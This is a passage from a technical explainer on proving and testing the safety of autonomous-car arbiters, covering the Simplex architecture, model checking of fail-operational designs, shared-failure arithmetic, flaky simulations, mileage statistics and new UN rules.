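Switching and timing problems make it even harder to predict everything a car with several competing programs will do. But engineers can design the arbiter so that one property of the whole car holds no matter what most of its software does. For example, they may be able to prove that the car always has room to stop before any obstacle it has detected, without knowing when it will change lanes or how its learned planner works. Such a proof holds only under certain conditions, so its value depends on how well a real car meets them.

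### Using a simple program to limit a complex one

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. According to Crenshaw (2008), it combines two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other. It was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical machines and update control software while it was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

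Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program always sorts a list correctly, but can't prove this for a faster, more complicated one. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, change or delete items. A small checker then goes through the result once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, even if somebody replaces the fast program with a worse one.

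A car can't use exactly this method, because there may be no way to tell whether a steering or braking command is correct. Simplex instead tests the state the command would lead to. If the fallback could still keep the vehicle safe from there, the arbiter allows the command, even if it is a poor one. Sha gives the real example of the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is complex software Boeing developed for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses older, simpler control laws from the 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions the secondary one can handle.

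### Recoverable states

A car can be certain to crash before it has broken any safety rule. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit the wall, but braking can't prevent the crash. A safety proof therefore needs a smaller set of states than those that break no rule, containing only states from which the fallback can keep the car safe from then on.

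*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls these states recoverable. If R is the set of recoverable states and x(t) is the state at time t, then

if x(t₀) is in R and the fallback is in control, x(t) is in R for every t ≥ t₀

Mathematicians call a set with this property invariant. The arbiter has to switch to the fallback before the driver program takes the car out of R. Because the arbiter checks the state only at intervals, designers usually shrink R by at least the furthest the state can move between two checks. If a check finds the state inside the smaller set, the driver program can't take the car out of R before the next check. Otherwise, the fallback takes over and keeps the car in R.

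This argument doesn't depend on how the driver program works, so engineers don't have to repeat a safety proof of this kind every time they update or retrain a car's driver program. The driver can even be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 whose student pilot passed out in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The plane fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up.

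### A car approaching a stationary obstacle

Suppose a car moves along a straight lane at speed v towards a stationary obstacle. The driver program can accelerate the car at no more than a. The fallback brakes at b, but the brakes take a time δ to respond. A state is recoverable if the gap to the obstacle is at least

r(v) = vδ + ½aδ² + (v + aδ)² / (2b)

This is the RSS minimum distance for a stationary vehicle ahead, with the brake delay δ as the response time. If the monitor checks the gap every T seconds, the car may travel for another T seconds before the next check. The monitor therefore uses a larger hand-over gap, h(v), given by the same formula with δ + T in place of δ. The driver program may continue only if the gap is at least h(v).

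The table uses a maximum acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, braking of 8, a brake delay of 0.2 seconds and a check every 0.1 seconds.

| Speed | Braking distance at constant speed | Recoverable gap | Hand-over gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.3 m | 8.8 m | 10.1 m |
| 20 m/s | 25.0 m | 30.1 m | 32.6 m |
| 30 m/s | 56.3 m | 63.8 m | 67.6 m |

The proof goes from one check to the next. Suppose the gap is at least h(v) at one check, and the driver program then issues any commands until the next. If the gap is still large enough for the car's new speed, the same reasoning applies to the following interval. If not, the fallback takes over, and the brakes respond within T + δ of the earlier check. The earlier gap was at least the longest distance the car could cover in that time plus the distance it then needs to stop, so the car stops before the obstacle. If the first check succeeds,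 the car never hits the obstacle, however many checks follow.

Now suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and its software first detects the obstacle at 25 metres. Until then, the monitor has no gap to measure, so it lets the driver program continue. On detection, the fallback takes over immediately, but the car covers 4 metres before the brakes respond. It then needs 25 metres to stop but has only 21, so it hits the obstacle at 8 metres per second, or 29 kilometres per hour. The reasoning from one check to the next is still valid, but the proof doesn't cover this case because it depends on the car being in a recoverable state when the monitor first measures the gap.

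The guarantee also requires the monitor and the fallback to run in every control cycle, according to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017). If a busy processor skips one check in this example, the car may need 35.2 metres at 20 metres per second, which is 2.6 metres more than the hand-over gap. As with RSS on a wet road, the guarantee fails if the car can't brake as hard as its designers assumed. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that physical failures can change how a machine responds, so that the original Simplex design no longer suits it.

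Real cars also steer, and the obstacles around them move, so the recoverable set depends on many more quantities than speed and distance. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that such sets are hard to calculate for complex systems, and that the usual method gives conservative approximations. The proof still holds if the approximation is too small, but the fallback then sometimes takes over unnecessarily.

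### Checking every state of an arbiter

In the braking example, one formula determines when to switch. An arbiter that manages several channels, computers and networks needs many rules, which engineers can verify with model checking. They describe the arbiter as a set of states and permitted steps, and specify a property such as "two channels never control the car at once". The model checker follows every permitted step from the initial state, and from each state it reaches, until it finds no new states. If it reaches a state that breaks the property, it outputs the steps that led there.

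An arbitrated system might have two channels, each of which is starting, ready, active or failed, and a link between them that either works or doesn't. A model of this system has at most 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states. If the backup channel becomes active whenever it stops receiving messages from the main one, a model checker would find that both channels end up controlling the car when the link breaks while the main channel is active. An engineer who tested only channel failures would miss this. Each further component multiplies the number of possible states, so realistic models soon become very large.

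*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to a BMW system that was already in road tests. The system has a main channel, a backup channel and four operating modes. Seven small programs on several computers choose the mode together. They have 30 states between them, which gives more than 6,000 combinations, and the model also includes five communication buses and 25 signal connections.

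The researchers checked 48 single faults and all 2,256 ordered pairs of them. Checking the pairs alone took seven days. The requirements included activating a working fallback within 200 milliseconds of a failure and never running two modes at once. They found one error, in which two modes could become active together given particular timing during the recovery of a communication bus.

The model assumes that all seven programs compute in step, which the programs in a real car generally don't. Schmid and colleagues argue that letting faults occur at any moment compensates for this. That covers many fault timings but not every order in which messages could arrive, and the order and timing of messages caused the errors in Menard and colleagues' brake assistant.

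*A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) describes a design with a main channel, a simpler safety channel and an emergency channel that can only brake. An arbiter chooses among five modes. The verification includes cases where messages arrive out of order.

| Mode | When the arbiter uses it | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | No fault | Drives normally |
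| Detour | Fault in the safety channel | Drives to a repair shop using the main channel |
| Comfort Stop | Fault in the main channel, or road conditions outside its design limits | Pulls over gently using the safety channel |
| Safe Stop | Fault in the main control computer or main network | Pulls over quickly or stops in its lane |
| Emergency Stop | A further fault during Detour or Comfort Stop | Brakes without using its sensors |

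The model consists of 746 lines of mCRL2, a specification language. Fu and colleagues checked it against five requirements. The system must never reach a deadlock, a state in which no further step is possible, and exactly one working component must always control the car. The other three cover changes between modes.

An early version met all five when the network could hold one or two waiting messages. With room for three, the model had 215 million states, and after more than 10 days of computing the researchers found a deadlock. The safety computer had filled the main network with reports of a faulty sensor. The main computer then detected a fault in the safety computer and tried to send the Detour command, but the network had no room for it. The researchers fixed this by letting the main computer receive reports while it waits to send.

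The final version had over 1 billion states and 10 billion transitions, and it met all five requirements. The paper also gives a figure of just over 2 million states, without linking it to a particular configuration. Results for one and two waiting messages didn't carry over to three, so the result for three doesn't show that the design would work with four.

The proof also depends on some generous assumptions: every fault is permanent and the system always detects it, mode changes are instantaneous, and the backup network never fails. The model allows only combinations of faults that leave the arbiter a usable mode, which excludes the worst cases. It contains no roads or distances, and it counts the car as safe as soon as a Safe Stop or Emergency Stop begins. The proof therefore establishes that the right component sends the command to stop, but not that the car stops in time.

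### Agents that act on stored beliefs

Model checking can also cover the decision to brake or hand over to a human. *Reliable Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Alves, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes such a decision program for a simulated taxi on a small grid. The program consists of explicit plans whose conditions refer to stored statements called "beliefs", such as "there is an unavoidable obstacle". The model checker works on the program itself, so engineers don't have to write a separate model that might differ from it.

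They specified four properties:

- If the program's beliefs include an unavoidable obstacle and a human who isn't ready to take over, it applies the brakes.
- If the human is ready and there is an unavoidable obstacle or a harsh environment, such as an icy road, it eventually aims to hand over control.
- If the environment is harsh and the human isn't ready, it slows down.
- If the obstacle is avoidable, it eventually aims to keep control itself.

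These properties connect beliefs with actions, and they hold even if the beliefs are wrong. Shortly before the Tempe crash, Uber's software predicted that the pedestrian would travel along the next lane. A verified agent that stored this prediction as a belief would have had no reason to brake. "Eventually" also sets no deadline, so a program that handed over control ten minutes after detecting ice would satisfy the second property.

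### Avoiding collisions and still arriving

Computer scientists call "never drive into an obstacle" a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. A car that never moves satisfies it, and in the braking example the proof would still be valid if the monitor rejected every command. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the car reaches its destination. Freedom from deadlock doesn't ensure this, because a parked car whose computers exchange status messages forever always has another step available.

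In the sorting example, the slow program also finishes the job, so the system is certain to produce a correct result. A fallback that only brakes does not guarantee that the vehicle will make progress. Designers who want that guarantee need a fallback that can keep driving, or a separate proof of progress. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* observes that earlier work on run-time filtering has concentrated on immediate safety, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Its mission monitor also covers checkpoints, restricted areas and the remaining budget.

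*Reachability-based Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (Ahn, Berntorp and colleagues, 2020) proves both kinds of property for a program developed at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories (MERL). The program decides when a car should switch to its next driving mode, such as from following a lane to stopping at a line. For each goal, it computes a backward reachable set, which is the set of all states from which the car can still reach that goal. It keeps the car inside the sets for all its remaining goals. To prevent collisions, it allows a change of mode only if the car can avoid every state from which a collision is inevitable.

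Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and needs 4 seconds to change lanes before an exit. It must begin at least 80 metres before the exit. At 120 metres it can wait 2 seconds for a better gap, but at 80 metres it has to start moving over or give up the exit. A planner that simulates only the next 3 seconds covers only 60 metres, so by the time the exit comes within range, it is too late to change lanes.

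If traffic blocks the next lane, the program stays in its current lane and uses an alternative route from the navigation system. The liveness proof therefore assumes that the destination remains reachable from every mode. A traffic jam that never cleared could make this assumption false without making the car less safe.

The program uses a simpler model of the car's motion than the motion planner below it. Ahn and colleagues treat the difference as a disturbance of limited size, and allow for it by shrinking the backward reachable sets and enlarging the areas the car must avoid. If the error in the lane-change example could add 5 metres to the distance needed, the car would have to begin changing lanes 85 metres before the exit. They tested the system on small car-like robots and considered only junctions where every driver must stop.

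### Proofs around a learned planner

Model checkers that explore states one by one can't check every state of a planner that takes camera images as input. Just ten pixels, each with 256 brightness levels, have about 10²⁴ possible combinations, far more than the billion states in Fu and colleagues' model. Other methods can prove properties of neural networks without trying every input, but they don't scale to the large networks in current driving systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that complete verification of realistic systems with learned components still isn't feasible, and recommends Simplex as protection while the system runs.

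A proof about a learned driver still depends on reliable information about obstacles. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds a conventional lidar detector whose limits engineers can calculate. The detector is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ kx + c, where k and c depend on the sensor and the algorithm. For example, if k were 0.02 and c were 0.1 metres, it would be certain to detect a 60-centimetre object within 25 metres.

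This distance sets a maximum speed. With the braking values used earlier, a car that can rely on detecting an obstacle only within 25 metres can drive no faster than 17.2 metres per second. If new lidar data arrive only every half second, the limit falls to 14.0 metres per second. For a 30-centimetre object, which the detector is certain to find only within 10 metres, the limit is 9.9 metres per second even with a check every 0.1 seconds. The proof no longer assumes that perception is perfect, but someone still has to choose the smallest object the car must be able to stop for.

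The 2022 design stops the car for any obstacle that the learned software has missed, even one in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces such stops in two ways. The safety program can send the obstacle's position back to the planner and request a new plan, and it brakes only if that plan also fails the check. It can also use the lane markings that the learned software detects to tell which lane the obstacle is in. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane but only releases the throttle for one in the next lane.

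Using learned lane markings is controversial because certification standards prohibit safety programs from relying on learned outputs that cannot be verified. Bansal and colleagues prove that the car remains protected against missed obstacles as long as the lane markings are correct and lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other's output. They also prove that the safety program must not use any data that the learned obstacle detector depends on, because an error in shared data could affect both.

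If lane detection and obstacle detection both fail, the new design is riskier than the 2022 design. The 2022 design would brake for an obstacle that the new one wrongly placed in the next lane. If an error has a 50% chance of passing from each program to the next, the chance of an unsafe result is 50% with the 2022 design, 62.5% with the new one and 75% without any safety program. In the experiments, a single neural network, TransFuser++, supplied both the lane markings and the obstacle detections, so the same bad image could plausibly spoil both, and the proof doesn't cover how often that happens.

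In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce unnecessary interventions by giving a mobile robot several fallback controllers. Each controller can recover from its own set of states, and the system chooses a controller according to the situation. This lets the driver program, which learned by imitation, operate in a wider range of states. It also makes the fallback a switched system of the kind in Branicky's example, so the proof must also cover switches between the fallback controllers. The robot stayed safe when the researchers injected faults.

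None of these proofs covers a complete driving system on a public road. The table lists what each one takes for granted.

| Work | What the researchers verified | Perception | Other road users | Timing | Learned planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmid and colleagues | Mode switching with up to two faults | Outside the model | Outside the model | All programs compute in step | Outside the model |
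| Fu and colleagues | Mode switching with several faults | System detects every fault | Outside the model | Mode changes take no time | Can fail in any way |
| Alves and colleagues | Four links between beliefs and actions | Beliefs match the road | Appear only as obstacles | No deadlines | None |
| Ahn and colleagues | No collisions, and arrival at the destination | Works normally | Move as predicted | Fixed time steps | Any planner that finds feasible paths |
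| Bansal and colleagues | Braking for obstacles the learned software misses | Sensors work, obstacles are tall enough | Stationary | Measurements arrive on time | Black box |

The last row excludes a pedestrian who steps into the road. Bansal and colleagues note that their guarantee also holds for objects moving away from the car, which makes it useful on motorways, but they describe crossing traffic as an open problem. Their driving simulations included no other traffic.

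Engineers can remove some assumptions by adding another verified component. For instance, the lidar guarantee requires the car to stay below 17.2 metres per second, and a second monitor could enforce that limit. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) combines several Simplex monitors in this way, using proofs in which one component's guarantee satisfies another's assumption. The speed monitor would need an accurate speed measurement, so each addition replaces one assumption with another that should be easier to check.

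## What testing and driving records can show

Every proof about an arbitrated car assumes some facts, such as how hard the brakes work or how soon a detector finds an obstacle. Engineers have to establish these facts by testing and driving. They also need evidence about what the proofs leave out, including how often the channels fail together and how the car behaves after a switch. Some of that evidence is easy to collect, but the most important figures concern rare events that involve several parts at once.

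### Why component tests and recordings fall short

Suppose a car has three channels and an arbiter that selects one of them ten times a second. In one second, the arbiter can produce 3¹⁰, or 59,049, different sequences of choices. Tests in which each channel drives alone cover only three of them. Most of the others will never happen on a road, but 54 of them involve only one switch, and single-channel tests miss those too. The search for interaction failures in IEE's systems showed that some combinations fail even though the responsible function passes when tested alone.

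Recorded drives only partly solve this problem. Engineers can feed the recorded sensor data to a new arbiter and log its choices, but as with a rerun decision log, this works only until the arbiter issues a command that differs from the recorded one.

For example, suppose the recorded car drove at a steady 20 metres per second, and the new arbiter selects a channel that brakes at 3 metres per second squared. The car would be 6 metres behind its recorded position after 2 seconds and 24 metres behind after 4 seconds, but the recorded camera images would still show the road from the old position. If a human driver was following 20 metres behind at the same speed, the replay would keep that driver at the recorded speed and show a collision after about 3.7 seconds. A real driver would probably have slowed down. The replay can also miss a danger, because a pedestrian who waited for the recorded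 car to pass might have stepped out in front of a slower one.

A simulator can let the other road users react, but the result then depends on how it models them. In the nuPlan tests, Mosaic scored 1.5 points lower when the surrounding vehicles reacted than when they followed their recorded paths.

Recordings are still useful for finding moments to examine more closely. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called Foresee, which searches simulated drives without a failure for moments when another road user came close to the car's path. It then reruns a short scene around each moment in simulation, with the nearest road user behaving differently. This exposed 38% more failures than an established failure predictor and 129% more than choosing the moments at random.

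Many drives that counted as passes were therefore close to a collision. It is harder to tell how close they were, because Foresee can give the other vehicle any steering angle the simulator accepts, including a sharp swerve that no driver could have avoided.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

Testing parts separately shows very little about how often they fail together. Mobileye's primary, guardian and fallback design, for example, fails when any two of its three parts fail. If each part fails independently with probability p, the probability of this is about 3p². With p at 1 in 1,000, the design fails about 3 times in a million, so a single part is more than 300 times as likely to fail.

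If 1% of each part's failures have a cause that disables all three parts at once, such as low sun that blinds every camera, that shared cause contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or 10 in a million. The other 99% of failures contribute about 2.9 in a million through independent double failures, so the total is about 13 in a million. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, where beta is the fraction of a part's failures that have a shared cause.

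| Shared portion of each part's failures | Independent double failures, per million | Shared failures, per million | Total, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 0.3% | 3.0 | 3 | 6.0 |
| 1% | 2.9 | 10 | 12.9 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 100 | 102 |

At 1%, the shared cause accounts for more than three quarters of the total. Halving every part's independent failures would reduce the total only to 10.7 in a million, while halving the shared failures would reduce it to 7.9.

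As parts become more reliable, shared failures matter more relative to independent ones. The two contribute equally when the shared portion of failures is about 3p, where p is the chance that a single part fails. That is 0.3% for parts that fail once in a thousand and 0.0003% for parts that fail once in a million. Such small portions are very hard to measure. If engineers examined 300 failures of one part and found that none affected the others, the shared portion could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. For parts that fail once in a thousand, they could then claim a total failure probability of 13 in a million, but not 3 in a million.

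### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

The best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986). Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on the same million random inputs.

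The programs were good individually. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 130 inputs. In fact, this happened on 1,255 inputs, and eight programs failed together on two of them.

*Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) found two reasons why the students' programs failed on the same inputs. The students had made some of the same mistakes, and some inputs were difficult for many solutions, so different mistakes could also cause failures on them.

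Eckhardt and Lee had put this effect into a formula in 1985. If θ is the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input, two independently written versions both fail with probability

(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose 1% of pedestrians are half-hidden, and each of two detectors independently misses a tenth of them and nobody else. Each detector then misses one pedestrian in 1,000. Both miss the same pedestrian in one case in 10,000, even if they share no code, whereas multiplying their overall miss rates would give one in a million.

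Supporters of multi-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis, objected that the experiment had used inexperienced programmers and had not followed the rigorous development process that the method requires. Knight and Leveson answered in 1990 that they had tested whether versions fail independently and had not claimed that using several versions is useless. Their counts show that combining three versions would have helped, but much less than if failures had been independent. If a system of three versions fails whenever two of them do, the average trio would have failed on about 37 inputs, a 19-fold improvement on a single version. With independent failures, it would have failed on about one.

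The programs were small and had nothing to do with driving, so neither ratio applies to a car. In the Mosaic tests, which measured driving planners directly, joint failures were nearly a hundred times as common as they would be if the planners failed independently. Some of these failures may come from scenes with no safe trajectory, where any planner would fail.

### Identical simulations with different outcomes

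Simulation lets engineers count shared failures without endangering anyone, and most testers assume that the same test always gives the same result. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) examined that assumption in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, using five test set-ups and the simulators CARLA and BeamNG. They measured two kinds of variation: a test is soft flaky if a measurement, such as the smallest distance between the car and another vehicle, differs between identical runs, and hard flaky if some runs pass and others fail.

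Suppose a car leaves gaps of 0.8, 0.5, 0.6, 0 and 0.7 metres between itself and a bicycle in five identical runs of a test. The soft flakiness is 0.8 metres, the difference between the largest gap and the smallest. The test is also hard flaky, because the car touched the bicycle in only one run.

Depending on the set-up, 4% to 68% of the tests showed notable variation in a measurement from run to run, and 1% to 74% changed between pass and fail. The set-up that checked only lane keeping had the fewest flaky tests. In one CARLA test, the car avoided a bicycle in one run and hit it in another. In a second test, the car drove normally in one run but left the road and crashed into a building in another.

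A single run can therefore miss a failure. When Amini and colleagues ran each test several times and kept the worst result, they found between 12 and 888 more failures than with single runs. They also trained classifiers that flagged flaky tests fairly reliably from a single run, which would let engineers repeat only those tests.

Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran 220 CARLA scenarios ten times each with the learned driving system TransFuser++. The result changed between runs in 96 scenarios (43.6%), 46 of which produced three or more different results. They counted a result as different if the number of violations changed, so a scenario with one collision in some runs and two in others counts as changed even though the car failed every time. In another simulator, MetaDrive, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios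 changed. MetaDrive is simpler and the researchers used a different driving system there, so the comparison doesn't show which simulator is better.

In 217 of the CARLA scenarios, the runs diverged within the first three sets of sensor data. A tiny difference at the start can then grow. In one motorway scene, the neighbouring vehicle sometimes cut in ahead of the car and caused a severe collision. In other runs it stayed slightly further back and caused a milder collision, from which the car recovered. Collisions with other vehicles were among the results that varied most, which makes them harder to use for comparing two arbiters.

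A test that fails only some of the time has to be repeated many times to show whether a change has fixed the problem. If the test has a 30% chance of failing, a single run passes 70% of the time, and five runs all pass 17% of the time. If the chance is 10%, ten runs all pass 35% of the time. An engineer who sees one failure, changes an arbiter's threshold and then sees one pass has almost no evidence that the change made a difference.

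*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky and that the researchers discarded them when they built their dataset. Discarding them makes the remaining results easier to repeat, but it may remove the tests an arbiter's designers need, since a result is most likely to change between runs when the car is close to a threshold.

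Testers can also run the same test in more than one simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) is based on the idea that a result is more reliable when two simulators agree on it. But two simulators can share an error, for example if neither models a wet road correctly.

The source of the variation also matters. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) distinguishes randomness in the algorithm under test from variation in the infrastructure that runs it. Testers should remove faults in the simulator's start-up, but they should keep variation in the order of the car's own messages, because the real car will have it too, as the AUTOSAR brake assistant did. If they suppress both kinds, their results will be repeatable but won't represent the real car.

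### Whether failures cluster

Engineers would like to assume that a car that passes a test at gaps of 10 and 20 metres also passes at 15. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) provides data on this for four research systems (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive). InterFuser is especially relevant here because it has a separate safety module that adjusts the speed planned by its neural network.

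Each test places the car at a point where it can wait or go, for example where its road merges with a main road. A second car approaches on the main road, and a third is stopped further ahead. The researchers vary the distances to both. They first measure how quickly each autopilot accelerates and brakes, then use this to calculate the distances at which it is safe to go. For example, if merging takes 1.8 seconds and the approaching car travels at 5 metres per second and needs 2.3 metres to stop, the smallest safe gap is 5 × 1.8 + 2.3 = 11.3 metres. Every test has a safe solution, and the autopilot under test also drives the approaching car, so any collision is a failure of that autopilot.

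The researchers ran each test five times because CARLA could supply different sensor data for the same situation. The table shows InterFuser merging from a standstill with the arriving car 11.3 metres away.

| Distance to the stopped car ahead | Waited safely | Merged safely | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 80 m | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 200 m | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 240 m | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 360 m | 1 | 0 | 4 |
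| 400 m | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 520 m | 4 | 1 | 0 |

InterFuser drives no faster than 5 metres per second, so it should make no difference whether the stopped car is 200 or 400 metres away. Yet the outcome varied at all 12 distances from 80 metres upwards. Of the 60 runs at these distances, 25 ended with InterFuser's car waiting, 16 with a safe merge and 19 with a collision. In one of the two collisions at 400 metres, InterFuser's car hit the arriving car, and in the other the arriving car hit InterFuser's.

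This scatter occurred mostly at the distances where the autopilot changes from waiting to going. InterFuser always waited when the arriving car was 5 metres away, and always merged safely when the car was at least 30 metres away and there was room ahead. Li and colleagues found the same general pattern in the other autopilots, except where one of them failed almost every test of a given kind. Testers can therefore learn a lot by finding the distances where an autopilot's behaviour changes and running many tests near them.

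But some failures lay outside this zone. At four settings with gaps of 15 to 25 metres, InterFuser collided in one run out of five, although it always merged safely at some settings with the same gap and less room ahead. All four autopilots failed some tests while passing harder ones, but only Apollo did so among the four modular driving systems that the researchers had tested earlier. Passing a hard test is therefore poor evidence that a learned system will pass an easier one.

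A system can also pass a test for the wrong reason. InterFuser and MILE did well in tests where a traffic light turned yellow and the safe choice was often to drive on. Further tests showed that both would drive through a light that was already red.

None of these four autopilots could wait safely at crossings with a yield sign, whereas three of the four modular systems could. Li and colleagues didn't measure how often two autopilots failed in the same situation, but an arbiter choosing among the four at a yield sign would have had none it could rely on to give way. All four are research systems with top speeds of only 4 to 6.5 metres per second, and the results don't show how commercial systems compare.

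### How far a car must drive

Driving on real roads avoids the simulator's errors, but rare failures take enormous distances to measure. Suppose a certain kind of failure happens at an average rate of λ per kilometre. If the rate is constant and the failures are independent, the chance of driving D kilometres without one is

e^(−λD)

This chance falls to 5% when λD is about 3. After D kilometres without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate λ is below 3/D.

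To show that a failure happens less than once in 100 million kilometres, a fleet has to drive 300 million kilometres without a failure. A thousand cars that each drive 300 kilometres a day would take 1,000 days to cover that distance. If one failure occurs, the required distance rises to about 474 million kilometres.

For an arbiter, even this overstates the evidence, because most kilometres involve no difficult choice. If it switches channels for safety once every 10,000 kilometres, 300 million kilometres contain 30,000 such switches. If none of them led to a failure, we can be 95% confident that the arbiter fails in fewer than one switch in 10,000. If the company then moves the cars to a city where the channels disagree, and the arbiter switches, ten times as often, the same evidence shows only that it fails less than once in 10 million kilometres, even if each switch is no more dangerous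 than before. An outsider cannot do this calculation if the company reports the distance driven but not the number of switches.

### What an update does to earlier evidence

The formula assumes the car stays the same, but companies update their software much more often than every 1,000 days. If the same fleet received an update every six weeks, each version would drive about 12.6 million kilometres. Driving that distance without a failure would support a rate of at most one failure per 4.2 million kilometres. Adding the versions' distances together is valid only if the updates haven't made this kind of failure more likely, and that is usually what the company is trying to show.

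Updating one channel can also make the failure rates measured for unchanged channels out of date. Suppose a backup channel fails in 1 of 1,000 takeovers in easy situations and 1 of 50 in hard ones. Over a given distance, the old main channel handed over 900 times in easy situations and 100 times in hard ones, so the backup failed 0.9 + 2 = 2.9 times on average. An improved main channel handles the easy situations itself and hands over only in the 100 hard ones. The backup now fails twice on average over the same distance, so the car is safer. But the backup's failure rate per takeover has risen from 0.29% to 2%, although its code hasn't changed. An engineer who applied the old rate to the 100 remaining takeovers would expect 0.29 failures instead of 2.

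Some evidence can remain valid after a software update. If the new software reproduces every command in an old recording, the recording also counts as a drive by the new software, because the car and the traffic would have moved in the same way. This is the only case in which replay shows how the new software would have handled the whole drive. It may apply to a small correction to a rule that is seldom used. A retrained neural network will usually produce slightly different trajectories almost everywhere, so the recording is valid for the new version only up to the first difference that matters. A Simplex proof also remains valid if the update does not change the checker, the fallback or their assumptions.

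### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers functional insufficiencies. Developers who follow it are expected to identify the conditions under which a system that works as designed becomes dangerous, test the known ones and search for unknown ones. This analysis should include conflicts between functions if they can create a hazard.

UL 4600 (third edition, 2023), a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. The argument must address issues such as redundancy, common causes of failure and changes to the product. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, is a technical specification on designing, verifying and validating automated driving systems. Under these documents, developers can choose an arbiter that uses votes, priorities or cross-checks,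 but they have to justify the result.

International law has recently moved in the same direction. On 24 June 2026, WP.29, a United Nations vehicle forum, adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the framework as built around a safety case and a safety management system (the organisation and procedures a manufacturer uses to control risk).

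One of the two instruments is a Global Technical Regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), its proposal requires tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, as well as monitoring and reporting after the vehicles enter service. The manufacturer's safety case must show that the system can safely perform the entire driving task. That task includes the arbiter's choices, so evidence about each channel alone would not be enough.

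The other instrument is a UN Regulation for approving cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The final amendments gave it the number 185 and changed its requirements for fallbacks and data recording (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

Adoption doesn't make either text binding everywhere. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), written before the vote, explains that the Global Technical Regulation takes effect through each country's own rule-making. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the practical questions still on the drafting group's list in May 2026 included how to treat system updates and how to monitor systems in service. Both matter for a car whose channels change separately. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* as the beginning of a framework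 and cautioned against treating them as final proof that the technology is safe.

### What an arbiter should log

Monitoring a car in service is of limited use if nobody can work out why it chose one channel over another. The car's recorded path and video show what happened, but not the data the arbiter acted on, which may have been late, wrong or incomplete. To reconstruct a decision, engineers need the following records for each cycle.

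| Record | What engineers can work out from it |
|---|---|
| Every channel's proposed trajectory, including rejected ones | Whether a safer option was available |
| Every channel's world model | Which channel had detected the danger |
| The time at which each sensor took its measurement, and the order in which the arbiter processed the messages | Whether the arbiter compared data from different moments |
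| Missing, late and repeated messages | Whether a channel was silent or slow |
| Each check result and score, with the margin between the best two options | How close the arbiter was to a different choice |
| The arbiter's memory, such as the channel in control, the time since the last switch and any adjusted thresholds | Why the same scene led to a different choice on another day |
| Random draws and the rule that broke a tie | Whether chance or list order decided the outcome |
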